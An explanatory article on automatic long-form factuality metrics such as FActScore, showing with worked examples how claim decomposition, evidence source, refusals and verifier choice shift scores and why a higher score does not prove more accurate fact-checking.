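# Why a higher factuality score is not always better: how to judge whether the score is correct

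## How automatic fact-checking turns a text into a percentage

Automatic factuality evaluation uses software to estimate how much of a machine-written text is accurate. The usual method splits the text into short claims, looks for evidence on each one, labels each claim as supported or not supported, and reports the percentage supported. Researchers use this percentage to compare language models and to check whether a new model makes up less than its predecessor. Some also train models to score higher. Much of this work descends from FActScore, a metric that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed on biographies written by chatbots.

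*Factual precision* is the share of a text's claims that a chosen evidence source supports. A *factuality score* is the percentage that a particular checking procedure reports as its estimate of that share. The score depends on the procedure as well as the text, so changing the procedure can change the score even if the text stays the same. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), Wanner and colleagues reported that FActScore varies with the method used to split the text into claims, and that the method that yields a higher score does not necessarily split the text better.

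### One sentence, step by step

Most systems have the same basic design, described in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). A decomposer (usually a language model) breaks each sentence into small statements, a retrieval module fetches evidence for each statement from a source such as Wikipedia or the web, a verifier uses that evidence to label the statement, and a last step combines the labels. *ElementCheck* (2026) proposes an alternative but also describes this design as typical. The whole procedure is called the *pipeline*, and the language model that wrote the text being checked is called the *text generator*.

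Min and colleagues print a sentence from a generated biography of Ylona Garcia, a television performer. According to the sentence, Garcia has appeared in various shows, among them *ASAP* (with the name spelled out in brackets), an instalment of *Wansapanataym Presents*, and *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. Splitting it gave eight statements, which human fact-checkers then labelled:

| Statement (wording shortened) | Label |
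|---|---|
| Garcia has been in various television shows | Supported |
| Garcia has been in *ASAP* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television show | Supported |
| Garcia has been in *Wansapanataym Presents* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents* is a television show | Irrelevant |
| Garcia has been in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
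| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show | Irrelevant |

Min and colleagues call such statements atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. *Subclaim* is more neutral, since nobody knows yet whether the statements are true. To produce them, Min and colleagues gave each sentence to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, with several examples of sentences already broken down. Human experts then revised the output, splitting InstructGPT's statements further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Deciding what counts as one piece of information was evidently often a matter of judgement.

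The next step is finding evidence. The human checkers could search all of English Wikipedia, while the automatic version of FActScore retrieves five passages from the Wikipedia page of the biography's subject. This restriction also eases a problem with pronouns, since several subclaims in the original list begin with "She" and a verifier cannot check them unless "she" is identified. Other pipelines rewrite each subclaim so that it can stand alone, a step known as decontextualisation.

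In the automatic version, a language model then labels the subclaim. It receives the passages, the subclaim and the question "True or False?". The human checkers could also choose Irrelevant, which they used mainly for cases like the Garcia sentence. They found no support in Wikipedia for Garcia's part in two of the shows. Without those roles, the fact that each programme is a television show tells the reader nothing about Garcia.

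The last step is to divide the number of supported subclaims by the total. Four of the eight subclaims have support, so the sentence scores 50%. Leaving out the two irrelevant ones would make it four out of six, or 67%. FActScore includes irrelevant subclaims in the total, since the published label counts reproduce the published scores only under that rule. Excluding them would raise ChatGPT's score in the original study from 58% to roughly 65% without changing any label.

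### The definition of FActScore and its assumptions

For a whole response y, the definition is the same fraction:

f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in y)

The FActScore of a text generator is the average of f(y) over the prompts that the generator answers, so refusals are excluded. Every response counts equally, however long it is. Suppose a model writes one biography with 10 facts, all supported, and another with 40 facts, half of them supported. The average of the two scores is 75%, although the source supports only 30 of the 50 facts, or 60%. By default, the released software also lowers the score of any response with fewer than ten facts, according to its documentation, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms. The formula does not include this correction.

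Min and colleagues attach three assumptions to the definition, including that no one would dispute whether the source supports a fact. This mostly holds for biographies. Two annotators labelling the same facts agreed 91% of the time on average, but about 70% of their disagreements involved cases that were open to debate. For example, the title of Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia article calls him an inventor, but Alexander Graham Bell had built a metal detector decades before Fischer patented one. Texts that involve more interpretation will have more such cases, and Min and colleagues accept that the metric does not suit debatable subjects.

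They also assume that all facts are equally important. In the Garcia sentence, spelling out an abbreviation counts as much as naming a role. The problem is worse in the worked examples that Min and colleagues gave to InstructGPT, where a single clause about the astronaut Michael Collins joining NASA's third group of astronauts becomes five subclaims, each repeating the last with a few more words. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tested precision metrics on responses with errors in key information and found that the metrics were insensitive to those errors. The obvious remedy is to weight subclaims by importance, but according to the same paper, it is not clear where the weights should come from.

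The last assumption is that pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia, used a search agent to flag possible contradictions, and checked the flagged facts by hand. They confirmed that 23 facts (3.3%) contradicted something else in Wikipedia. The true rate is probably higher, because the agent can miss contradictions. In FEVEROUS, a standard set of claims for testing fact-checkers, they found contrary evidence within Wikipedia for 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported. For those claims, the verdict depends on which article the retrieval step finds. The assumption is therefore flawed, but the effect is fairly small compared with that of changing the source altogether.

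### The human study of 2023

Before automating the metric, Min and colleagues computed it by hand. They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, of varying fame and from different regions of the world, and asked three systems for a biography of each. Freelance fact-checkers labelled the biographies for about $4 each. A second annotator repeated a tenth of the work, and the annotators agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine.

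| System | Prompts answered | Facts per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the most obscure, so the overall 58.3% depends a good deal on whom Min and colleagues chose to ask about. They also built the automatic version, whose best variants came within about two points of the human scores.

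Newer models have long superseded all three systems, so their scores are out of date. The labelled data are still in use, and *TriQua* (2026) takes the 157 biographies that ChatGPT wrote as the reference for testing new metrics. Other pipelines reuse the prompts. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the OpenAI model o3 listed the relevant claims in each response, then browsed the web to mark each one as true, false or unsure. On the FActScore prompts, OpenAI reported errors in 1.0% of the claims made by gpt-5-thinking when that model could browse and 3.7% when it could not.

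The gap between ChatGPT's 58.3% and the later 99% does not measure how much the models improved. They certainly did improve, but the evidence source also changed from Wikipedia to the web, and the newer pipeline discards irrelevant claims before checking and has a separate label for doubtful ones. A year later, the unit had changed too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of whole responses that contain any error, in conversations that users had flagged as faulty. Under this measure, a long response with one wrong claim in fifty counts as a failure.

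### Supported and true

A claim is "supported" only relative to a source. *FactCorrector* (2026) formally defines a claim as supported if at least one passage in the source clearly supports it, and as unsupported otherwise. "Unsupported" therefore covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. Min and colleagues deliberately defined support relative to a source because, in their view, the truthfulness of a statement should depend on a source that readers consider reliable, and a checker can at least determine what such a source contains.

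A claim labelled unsupported can still be true. Min and colleagues took 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and searched for them on the rest of the web. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia did not mention. This small sample suggests that checking only against Wikipedia lowers the score modestly. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found a far larger effect when they compared several methods of training models to be accurate. They checked claims from biographies first against web search results and then against the Wikipedia article on each subject. With Wikipedia, precision was about twenty points lower for the models that wrote at length, and the ranking of the models changed. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had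 supported.

These two findings are compatible. When the weak models of 2023 made claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, most of those claims may well have been false, even though a single article omits many facts that a web search can confirm. In either case, when the pipeline finds no evidence for a true claim, it gives that claim the same label as a false one.

Verifiers also sometimes mark false claims as supported. Wikipedia's prose about the film *Kick* at one point credited its director with several debut awards, while a Wikipedia table correctly listed one. A verifier that retrieved only the prose would have made this error.

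### Precision and recall

Factual precision measures how accurate a text's claims are. *Beyond Precision* (2026) defines factual recall as the extent to which a text covers the facts that matter for answering the question. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports that most research on long texts has measured precision. A text can have high precision but low recall. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she regained her place in the succession and came to the throne.

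A common compromise, F1@K, adds a crude form of recall. Let S be the number of supported subclaims in a response and K the number that counts as enough. Then

recall = S ÷ K, capped at 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With K set at 30, a response that makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.30 and an F1@K of 0.45. One that makes 40 claims, 32 of them supported, has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1 and an F1@K of 0.89. Precision therefore ranks the first response higher, while F1@K ranks the second higher. But the text does not determine K. Amatya and colleagues found that setting K to the typical claim count of a different set of models changed F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses. The measure also counts supported claims regardless of their importance, so enough trivia about Mary's childhood would make up for omitting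 her accession.

Min and colleagues warned that a model which often declines to answer, or which states fewer facts, may get a higher FActScore without being more useful, and they recommended reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows how much abstention can matter by comparing two models on a set of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. If one counts only attempted questions, as FActScore does, the first was right 46% of the time and the second 24%. The first model did make far fewer false statements, but its higher percentage is not evidence that it knows more, because the two models gave almost the same number of right answers.

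### What the percentage describes

The fraction f(y) describes one text. Its average over many prompts describes the text generator, but only for prompts of that kind, since the average is lower for obscure people than for famous ones. Both numbers also depend on the pipeline that produced them.

The meaning of a change in the score depends on what else stayed fixed. Suppose a score rises from 60% to 70%. If a new model answered the same prompts and the same pipeline checked the answers, the rise is at least some evidence that the new model's claims are better supported. If only the decomposer changed, the texts are the same and cannot have become more accurate. The new score may be a better or worse estimate of their factual precision, and we can't tell which from its size. For example, the Garcia sentence scores 50% when split into eight subclaims, but 33% when split into three, one for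 each named show, because only one of the three is supported.

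## Why a larger score does not show that the fact-checking is better

Wanner and colleagues scored thousands of biographies several times, splitting the text in a different way each time. Under two of their tables of scores, they write that "a larger FActScore is not necessarily better" when judging how well a method splits text. They add that "high confidence that FActScore is correct" is what matters.

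Readers need this warning because they usually see factuality scores in comparisons of text generators, where a higher score is better. *ElementCheck* observes that earlier studies of long texts mainly evaluated the responses of language models, not the pipelines that score them. Wanner and colleagues' tables also compare decomposers.

### The argument

The reasoning behind the note is scattered through the paper. Put together, it has four steps:

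1. The text does not change. For a given evidence source and a given way of counting claims, its factual precision therefore does not change either.
2. Different pipelines report different scores for this text.
3. Different numbers cannot all equal the same quantity, so at most one of the scores is correct.
4. The size of a score does not reveal whether it is the correct one.

A higher score after changing the pipeline therefore does not show that the fact-checking has improved, just as one bathroom scale is not better than another merely because it shows a higher weight.

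When Min and colleagues tested their automatic checkers against human fact-checkers, they included a trivial one that labels every claim as supported. It gives every text 100%, the highest possible score, and it exceeded the human scores for InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI by 57.5, 41.7 and 28.5 points. A higher score therefore does not show that the checking is better, and neither does a lower one, because a checker that rejects every claim is just as useless.

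### Seven ways to split the same biographies

The evidence for the second step comes from 6,000 biographies that Min and colleagues had released. They cover 500 people, each described by 12 language models from 2022 and 2023, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models. Wanner and colleagues changed only the decomposer and kept the same texts, evidence source (Wikipedia) and verifier. Five of their six decomposers are prompts for the same language model. The sixth, PredPatt, is a rule-based program that splits sentences by their grammatical structure, and the language model then turns the fragments into proper sentences. They also ran a variant of FActScore's prompt with fewer examples.

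| Decomposer | What distinguishes it | Subclaims per biography | Average FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | Original instruction and examples | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| FActScore prompt, variant | One fixed example instead of seven | 33.9 | 35.3% |
| Chen prompt | Different instruction, same examples | 32.9 | 34.9% |
| CoNLL-U prompt | Adds a grammatical analysis of the sentence | 28.1 | 33.8% |
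| R-ND prompt | Examples split by hand, very finely | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| WiCE prompt | Instruction and examples from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| PredPatt | Grammar rules | 33.2 | 24.1% |

The averages run from 24.1% to 35.3%, but PredPatt accounts for most of that range. Some of its subclaims are odd. It turned a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", which is unlikely to appear in Wikipedia, and it produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash. The averages for the prompts differ by only 2.3 points. The differences are larger for individual text generators, up to 6 points for Alpaca 13B, an open model that scores 35.1% with one prompt and 41.1% with another. So the choice between sensible prompts has a moderate effect, at least on biographies in English, the only texts tested.

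The R-ND and WiCE prompts both give an average score of 33.0%, even though R-ND finds more than twice as many subclaims in the same texts. This agreement is partly a coincidence. GPT-4 scores 3.7 points higher with WiCE than with R-ND, Alpaca 13B scores 3.8 points lower, and such differences happen to cancel out over the 12 models. Matching averages therefore don't confirm that either pipeline is correct.

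Wanner and colleagues prefer the R-ND prompt because it produces the most subclaims that the original sentence supports. They consider the WiCE prompt a poor choice because it leaves too many claims joined together. Yet the two prompts' average scores are too close to tell them apart, and both are lower than the original FActScore prompt's. PredPatt has the lowest score and also the most obvious faults. In this experiment, the decomposer that the researchers judged best on other grounds had neither the highest nor the lowest score, so the score alone would not have identified it.

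### Whether a text has one factual precision

A critic could object to the argument's assumption that a text has a single factual precision, because that value is undefined until someone decides what counts as one claim. On this view, each decomposer measures something different, so their scores may all be correct even when they differ.

The critic has a good case, because the definition of an atomic fact leaves open how much counts as "one piece of information". Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, point out that researchers have no agreed definition. They wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative texts, revised them several times, and had two people split three documents independently. The results varied a good deal, as did those of language models given the same guidelines, though three documents is a small sample. The two people differed especially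 over how finely to split conditions and phrases joined by "and". In a poster accompanying the paper, Schmidt and colleagues ask how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall".

Pipelines differ in the same way. *TriQua* compares how three of them handle a short text that places France in Europe and gives its population as 64.5 million as of 2026, not counting its overseas departments. VeriScore extracts two claims, one about location and one about population. RefChecker extracts four, since it separates the year and the exclusion from the population figure. TriQua's own method also counts four units, but it keeps the year and the exclusion attached to the population figure as qualifiers. If only the year were wrong and both pipelines worked correctly, VeriScore would reject the whole population claim and report 50%, while TriQua would reject only the year qualifier and report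 75%.

In effect, a decomposer assigns weights to the contents of a text. Take a text that makes two statements, one supported and one not. If the decomposer leaves the unsupported statement whole and splits the supported one into m subclaims, all of them supported, then

score = m ÷ (m + 1)

This gives 50% for m = 1, 75% for m = 3 and 90% for m = 9. All of these splits can be faithful to the text.

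Wanner and colleagues seem aware of the difficulty, since they put "true" in quotation marks when they write about a text's true factual precision. They argue that the best estimate of it is the score from the best decomposer, but their idea of the best decomposer includes a preference for small units. The R-ND prompt is named after Bertrand Russell, whose theory of logical atomism inspired it, and a related approach in semantics called neo-Davidsonian. Each subclaim should ascribe a property to one thing or state a relation between two things. This is much clearer than "one piece of information", and small units do help to locate errors. Preferring them is still a choice, and someone who counts a date as one piece of information rather than three has not got any facts wrong. The decomposers also don't fully follow the rule. Given a sentence about the death of Alfred Hitchcock, none of them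 split the date into day, month and year, and none produced the subclaim that he had died.

If the critic is right, we can no longer assume that at most one of the scores is correct, because 50% and 75% can each be correct for its own unit. But the argument's conclusion still holds, and if anything it becomes stronger. When two scores measure different quantities, being larger does not make one a better estimate of what the other measures. Once a researcher has fixed the unit, the original argument applies in full, which is why its first step refers to a given way of counting claims.

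Some errors are also errors whatever the unit. Wanner and colleagues give the invented example of a sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. A decomposer makes a mistake if it adds that Babbage was a dancer or leaves out that he was a food critic. PredPatt adds many claims that the original sentences don't make. When a language model compared the subclaims with the original sentences, it judged only 86% of PredPatt's to be supported, against 94% to 98% for the various prompts. PredPatt's low score is therefore at least partly due to error. The small differences among the prompts could mostly reflect different units, in which case it makes little sense to ask which prompt is right.

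### Ranking models with an inaccurate pipeline

A more practical objection is that most people use these scores to find out which model is more accurate. If a pipeline lowered every model's score by ten points, the ranking would stay the same and the error would do no harm.

The biographies partly bear this out. In the figures that Wanner and colleagues report, four of the seven decomposers put all 12 models in exactly the same order. The other three reverse only a few of the 66 possible pairs: the variant with fewer examples reverses one, WiCE two and PredPatt three. But the reversals include some of the comparisons that people would have cared about most at the time:

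| Decomposer | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Alpaca 65B | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 55.9% | 52.2% | 46.9% | 43.6% |
| WiCE prompt | 54.8% | 51.4% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| PredPatt | 35.6% | 36.8% | 36.5% | 31.5% |

Alpaca 65B scores 3.3 points higher than InstructGPT with the FActScore prompt but 0.4 points lower with the WiCE prompt. With PredPatt, GPT-4 drops to third place, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B.

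These reversals are possible because switching from the FActScore prompt to PredPatt lowers some models' scores more than others. GPT-4's score drops by 20.3 points, while that of StableLM 7B, a much weaker model, drops by only 5.3. The proportional drop also varies, with the PredPatt score between 55% and 78% of the FActScore-prompt score, depending on the model. If all scores fell by the same number of points or by the same factor, the order would stay the same.

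FActScore's penalty for responses with fewer than ten subclaims probably caused the WiCE reversal. The WiCE prompt finds an average of only 10.9 subclaims in an Alpaca 65B biography, compared with 17.3 in one by InstructGPT, so many of Alpaca's biographies must have fallen below ten. When Wanner and colleagues filtered out subclaims that the original sentence did not support, Alpaca 65B rose four points to 47.0% and regained its lead. Removing less than 1% of its subclaims cannot explain that rise, which suggests that the filtered scores did not include the length penalty. If so, a decomposer that produces few subclaims puts models that write briefly at a disadvantage. The length penalty does not explain the reversal of GPT-4 and ChatGPT under PredPatt, which persisted after filtering, with GPT-4 at 43.8% and ChatGPT at 45.1%.

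In this experiment, changing the decomposer never reversed the order of two models that were ten or more points apart under the FActScore prompt. In all but one of the reversals, the models were less than four points apart under that prompt. The exception was Alpaca 65B, which was nine points behind GPT-4 under the FActScore prompt but scored higher with PredPatt.

### What a high correlation leaves out

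Researchers often defend a new pipeline by showing that its scores correlate with those of an established one, but two pipelines' scores can correlate closely and still rank some models differently. To save money, Wanner and colleagues replaced the language model that FActScore had originally used for splitting. They defended the change by showing that their scores for the 12 models had a correlation of 0.98 with the published ones. But ChatGPT fell from 60.4% to 52.2% and GPT-4 from 59.9% to 55.9%, which put GPT-4 ahead of ChatGPT.

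A correlation close to 1 means that the pairs of scores lie close to a straight line, not that they are equal. If one pipeline's scores were always exactly half of another's, the correlation would be perfect. The correlation can also be high simply because the models differ widely. When some models score 15% and others 60%, almost any reasonable pipeline will separate the weak from the strong, and that is enough to produce a high correlation even if the order among the best models is wrong.

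ChatGPT's score may have fallen because of refusals rather than the new splitting model. Wanner and colleagues mention that their data included refusals, which FActScore normally leaves out. The answer rates that Min and colleagues published fit this explanation well. The six models that had refused at least 9% of the prompts all lost between 1.7 and 8.2 points, while the six that had answered nearly every prompt moved by less than two points, mostly upwards. With the refusals filtered out, ChatGPT was back at 59.9%. Including refusals, which has nothing to do with how well facts are checked, probably caused most of the change.

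Later work also found high correlations alongside very different scores. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt FActScore with freely available models and compared it with two original versions on biographies by ten text generators. GPT-4 scored 73.1%, 59.9% and 50.1% under the three pipelines. The correlations exceeded 0.99, and the pipelines ranked the generators in the same order, except that one original version put ChatGPT in first place, half a point ahead of GPT-4.

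Even when a ranking is correct, the scores can misrepresent how much better one model is. Lage and Ostermann also tested several verifiers on the texts that human fact-checkers labelled in 2023. With a Qwen model as verifier, the score for InstructGPT was almost identical to the human score, but the score for PerplexityAI was 18.9 points too low. The ranking was still correct, but the gap between the two systems shrank from 29 points to about 10. It therefore helps to report the distance from human scores as well as the correlation, as *TriQua* does. The two measures can favour different pipelines. In one *TriQua* comparison, RefChecker had a higher correlation with human scores than TriQua (0.901 against 0.892) but also a larger average error (8.75 points against 8.45).

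All these text generators are old, and current models are much closer together. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) ran four pipelines, including FActScore, on summaries by people and by five 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All four pipelines gave the human summaries the highest scores, by average margins of 4 to 13 points, but none of the five models came first among the models on all four.

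The objection is weakest when the differences being compared are small. When Amatya and colleagues compared training methods, the evidence source and the language model used as judge each affected the results more than any of the methods did. Removing claims irrelevant to the prompt lowered precision by 4 to 15 points, depending on the model. An offset that varies this much can easily change which method scores highest.

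### When a higher score is evidence of accuracy

The fourth step of the argument, that we cannot tell which score is correct from their sizes, holds when we know nothing else about the pipelines, but often we do. If we know that a pipeline tends to give scores that are too low, a higher score from a revised version is some evidence that the revision has helped.

How much evidence depends on the size of the original error. Let p be the factual precision of a text and d the amount by which the old score falls short, so that

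old score = p − d

A higher new score is closer to p than the old score only if it is below p + d, so the rise must be smaller than 2d. Suppose the precision is 60% and the old pipeline reports 50%. Any new score between 50% and 70% is an improvement, but 75% is worse than the old score. So besides the direction of the error, we need to know its rough size, or have a reason to think that the revision removes its cause without introducing an error in the other direction.

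Replacing PredPatt with one of the prompts meets this condition fairly well. PredPatt generates claims that the text never made, and evidence for them is hard to find, which lowers the score. A decomposer that generates fewer of these claims should score higher, so the rise of nine points or more is a good sign. The same reasoning does not apply to the further rise from 33.0% with the R-ND prompt to 35.3% with the FActScore prompt, because nobody has shown that the R-ND prompt produces a score that is too low.

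Limited evidence is another known cause of low scores. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), human evaluators who could search the whole internet checked 786 subclaims from biographies. FActScore's labels agreed with theirs on 70% of the subclaims, while those from SAFE, a pipeline that searches the web, agreed on 84%. The paper attributes FActScore's disagreement with the evaluators mainly to the limited coverage of its evidence source. If the score rises after a switch from Wikipedia to the web, the new score is probably a better estimate of how much of the text is true, though not of how much of it Wikipedia supports.

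Finally, the known error has to apply to the texts in question. Min and colleagues scored the same human-labelled biographies with several automatic checkers. One combined a small LLaMA model with a second, statistical test, and another used ChatGPT to label the claims:

| Text generator | Human score | LLaMA-based checker | ChatGPT-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 41.1% | 47.6% |
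| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 58.7% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 61.6% | 72.3% |

Switching from the LLaMA-based checker to the ChatGPT-based one raises all three scores. For PerplexityAI, this reduces the error from 9.9 points to 0.8. For InstructGPT and ChatGPT, it increases the error. The LLaMA-based checker was within 1.4 points of the human score for both systems, while the ChatGPT-based one is off by 5.1 and 6.8 points. Someone who had tested the LLaMA-based checker only on PerplexityAI's biographies would have correctly concluded that it scores them too low. If they had assumed the same was true for InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's biographies, they would have replaced more accurate scores with less accurate ones.

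## How dropping, softening or repeating claims changes the score

Even if the verifier labels every subclaim correctly, the score can be wrong, because the decomposer decides which statements the verifier sees. The Babbage sentence from Wanner and colleagues, which calls him a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic, shows how much this matters. Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, was an English mathematician and philosopher, so take "French" and "food critic" as the false parts. A diagram in the paper splits the sentence in several ways, including these:

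| Subclaims about Babbage | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| French; mathematician; philosopher; food critic | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Mathematician | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |

The percentages are an illustrative calculation for a verifier that makes no mistakes, not a result from the paper. The third split scores 0% because a subclaim counts as supported only if the source supports all of it, and each pair contains one false part. Pairing the parts differently, as "mathematician and philosopher" and "French food critic", would give 50%.

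A faulty split can also produce the correct score. Another faulty split in the diagram adds the claims that Babbage was an engineer, which is true, and that he was a dancer, which presumably isn't. Adding both to the full split makes three of the six claims true, so the score is still 50%.

### The arithmetic

Let T be the number of subclaims in the full split and S the number that the source supports. The table shows how the score changes when the decomposer departs from that split.

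| Change | New score | Babbage sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | S ÷ T | 2 of 4, 50% |
| Drop t subclaims, s of them supported | (S − s) ÷ (T − t) | Without "food critic": 2 of 3, 67% |
| Soften k false subclaims into true ones | (S + k) ÷ T | "French" becomes "European": 3 of 4, 75% |
| Add r repeats of a true subclaim | (S + r) ÷ (T + r) | "Mathematician" twice more: 4 of 6, 67% |
| Split each true subclaim into m true ones | mS ÷ (mS + T − S) | m = 3: 6 of 8, 75% |

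Dropping subclaims raises the score exactly when s ÷ t is smaller than S ÷ T, which means that the dropped subclaims have support less often than the full list does. The rise is

(S ÷ T − s ÷ t) × t ÷ (T − t)

If the decomposer drops both "philosopher" and "food critic", one true and one false, the score stays at 50% even though half the content is missing. Dropping subclaims at random therefore makes individual scores noisier but barely changes the average over many texts. The average does shift if the dropped subclaims are true or false unusually often, and there are reasons to expect this. For example, Min and colleagues found that the later parts of a biography were less accurate than the earlier ones for all three systems they studied, so a decomposer that stopped before the end of each text would raise the scores.

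Softening a false subclaim raises the score more than dropping it does, as long as other false subclaims remain. Dropping "food critic" gives 67%, but softening it to "writer" gives 75%, because the softened version stays in the list and counts as correct.

Repeating a true subclaim enough times can bring the score as close to 100% as you like. Sixteen extra copies of "Babbage was a mathematician" would bring it to 18 out of 20, or 90%. Repeating a false subclaim lowers the score in the same way, and repeating every subclaim the same number of times leaves it unchanged. One of the worked examples in FActScore's prompt repeats every subclaim once. It lists four American football teams that a player named McCoy played for, then lists each again with the words "during his professional career". If one team were wrong, the score would be six out of eight, the same as three out of four without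 the repeats.

Splitting true statements more finely, as described earlier, affects the score in the same way as repeating them. For example, "Babbage was a mathematician" could be split into "Babbage had a profession", "Babbage worked in mathematics" and "Babbage was a mathematician". This adds two supported subclaims but gives the reader no new information.

### Uneven repetition in real splits

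Real splits often repeat some facts more than others. Wanner and colleagues print the splits that several prompts produced for the sentence about John Nash, which says in part that he earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in mathematics from the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University, in 1948. With the FActScore prompt, the subclaims about his degrees build on one another: Nash earned both degrees, then both from the institute, then both from the institute under its old and new names, then all of that in 1948. The split from the R-ND prompt states the institute once but the year three times, once for the degrees together and once for each degree.

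The sentence is accurate, but suppose that the text generator had got one detail wrong. Counting the subclaims that contain the mistake gives these scores:

| Wrong detail | FActScore prompt | R-ND prompt | WiCE prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year | 8 of 9, 89% | 6 of 9, 67% | 2 of 4, 50% |
| The institute | 6 of 9, 67% | 8 of 9, 89% | 2 of 4, 50% |

Both mistakes are single errors in the same sentence. With the FActScore prompt, the wrong institute lowers the score three times as much as the wrong year, and with the R-ND prompt the reverse is true. Neither prompt consistently gives higher scores. Over many texts, some of these differences will cancel out, but not if text generators make certain kinds of mistake, such as wrong dates, more often than others.

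To avoid this problem, Min and colleagues told their human fact-checkers in 2023 to concentrate on what each subclaim adds to the one before. If a person had won an Academy Award in 2013 and the text said it was a Grammy, the checkers were to reject "He won the Grammy Award" but accept "He won the Grammy Award in 2013", because the year was right. Under this rule, the checkers would reject only one subclaim in the FActScore split for either mistake about Nash. The automatic verifier receives each subclaim separately and cannot apply this rule, so it can disagree with the human checkers even when it reads the evidence correctly.

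### Softened claims

A decomposer softens a claim when it leaves out a specific detail, such as a date. PerplexityAI wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023, while Wikipedia gives November 2020. If the decomposer produces only "Teixeira became an American citizen", the error disappears and the verifier correctly accepts the remaining claim. PerplexityAI also wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker was his league's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. The verifier would also accept "Hacker won a pitching award".

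Superlatives and causal links can disappear in the same way. For example, "one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world" becomes "a Napoleonic museum". *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) discusses a sentence which says that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A decomposer could extract the victory and the reputation as two subclaims, but evidence for both would not show that the victory strengthened the reputation. Three people who checked the whole sentence against search results did not agree on a label, so the causal link, which a decomposer is most likely to lose, is also the hardest part to check.

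Softening is difficult to detect because the weaker subclaim usually follows from the original sentence. For example, a sentence saying that Babbage was French supports the subclaim "Babbage was European". A test that checks only whether the sentence supports each subclaim will therefore approve it, even though the claim that he was French goes unchecked. The instructions for the human checkers also addressed this. If a sentence said that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize while at the Sorbonne, checkers could accept "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" only if she was there when she won.

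Leaving out a detail can make a claim stronger, because words such as "reportedly", "possibly" and "at the time" limit a claim. In one of their hand-written examples, Wanner and colleagues start from a sentence saying that the film *The Host* became the highest-grossing film in Korean history at the time, but their subclaim leaves out "at the time". A verifier that finds a current list of box-office records could reject the subclaim and lower the score, even though the original sentence was correct.

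Removing an attribution can lower or raise the score. PerplexityAI's biography of the actor Chadwick Boseman contained a prediction that his achievements would prove as heroic as those of his characters. Wikipedia quotes these words from a *Guardian* journalist, but the biography left out the attribution, and the human checkers marked the statement as unsupported. A decomposer that deleted "according to the *Guardian*" from an accurate quotation would cause the same result. But deleting the attribution from "According to the *Guardian*, Babbage was a mathematician" would remove the only error if the newspaper never wrote that.

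*ElementCheck* avoids much of this by giving the verifier the full sentence, with its negations, quantities and attributions, even when it checks parts of the sentence separately. However, it then gives the whole sentence a single label, which is "refute" if any part is refuted, so the Babbage sentence would get no credit for its two correct parts.

### What SAFE and VeriScore leave out

FActScore tries to check everything its decomposer produces, but some pipelines drop statements on purpose. SAFE, for example, starts with nearly the same prompt as FActScore, rewrites the subclaims to stand alone, and then asks a language model whether each is relevant enough to the question to check. It discards those that aren't.

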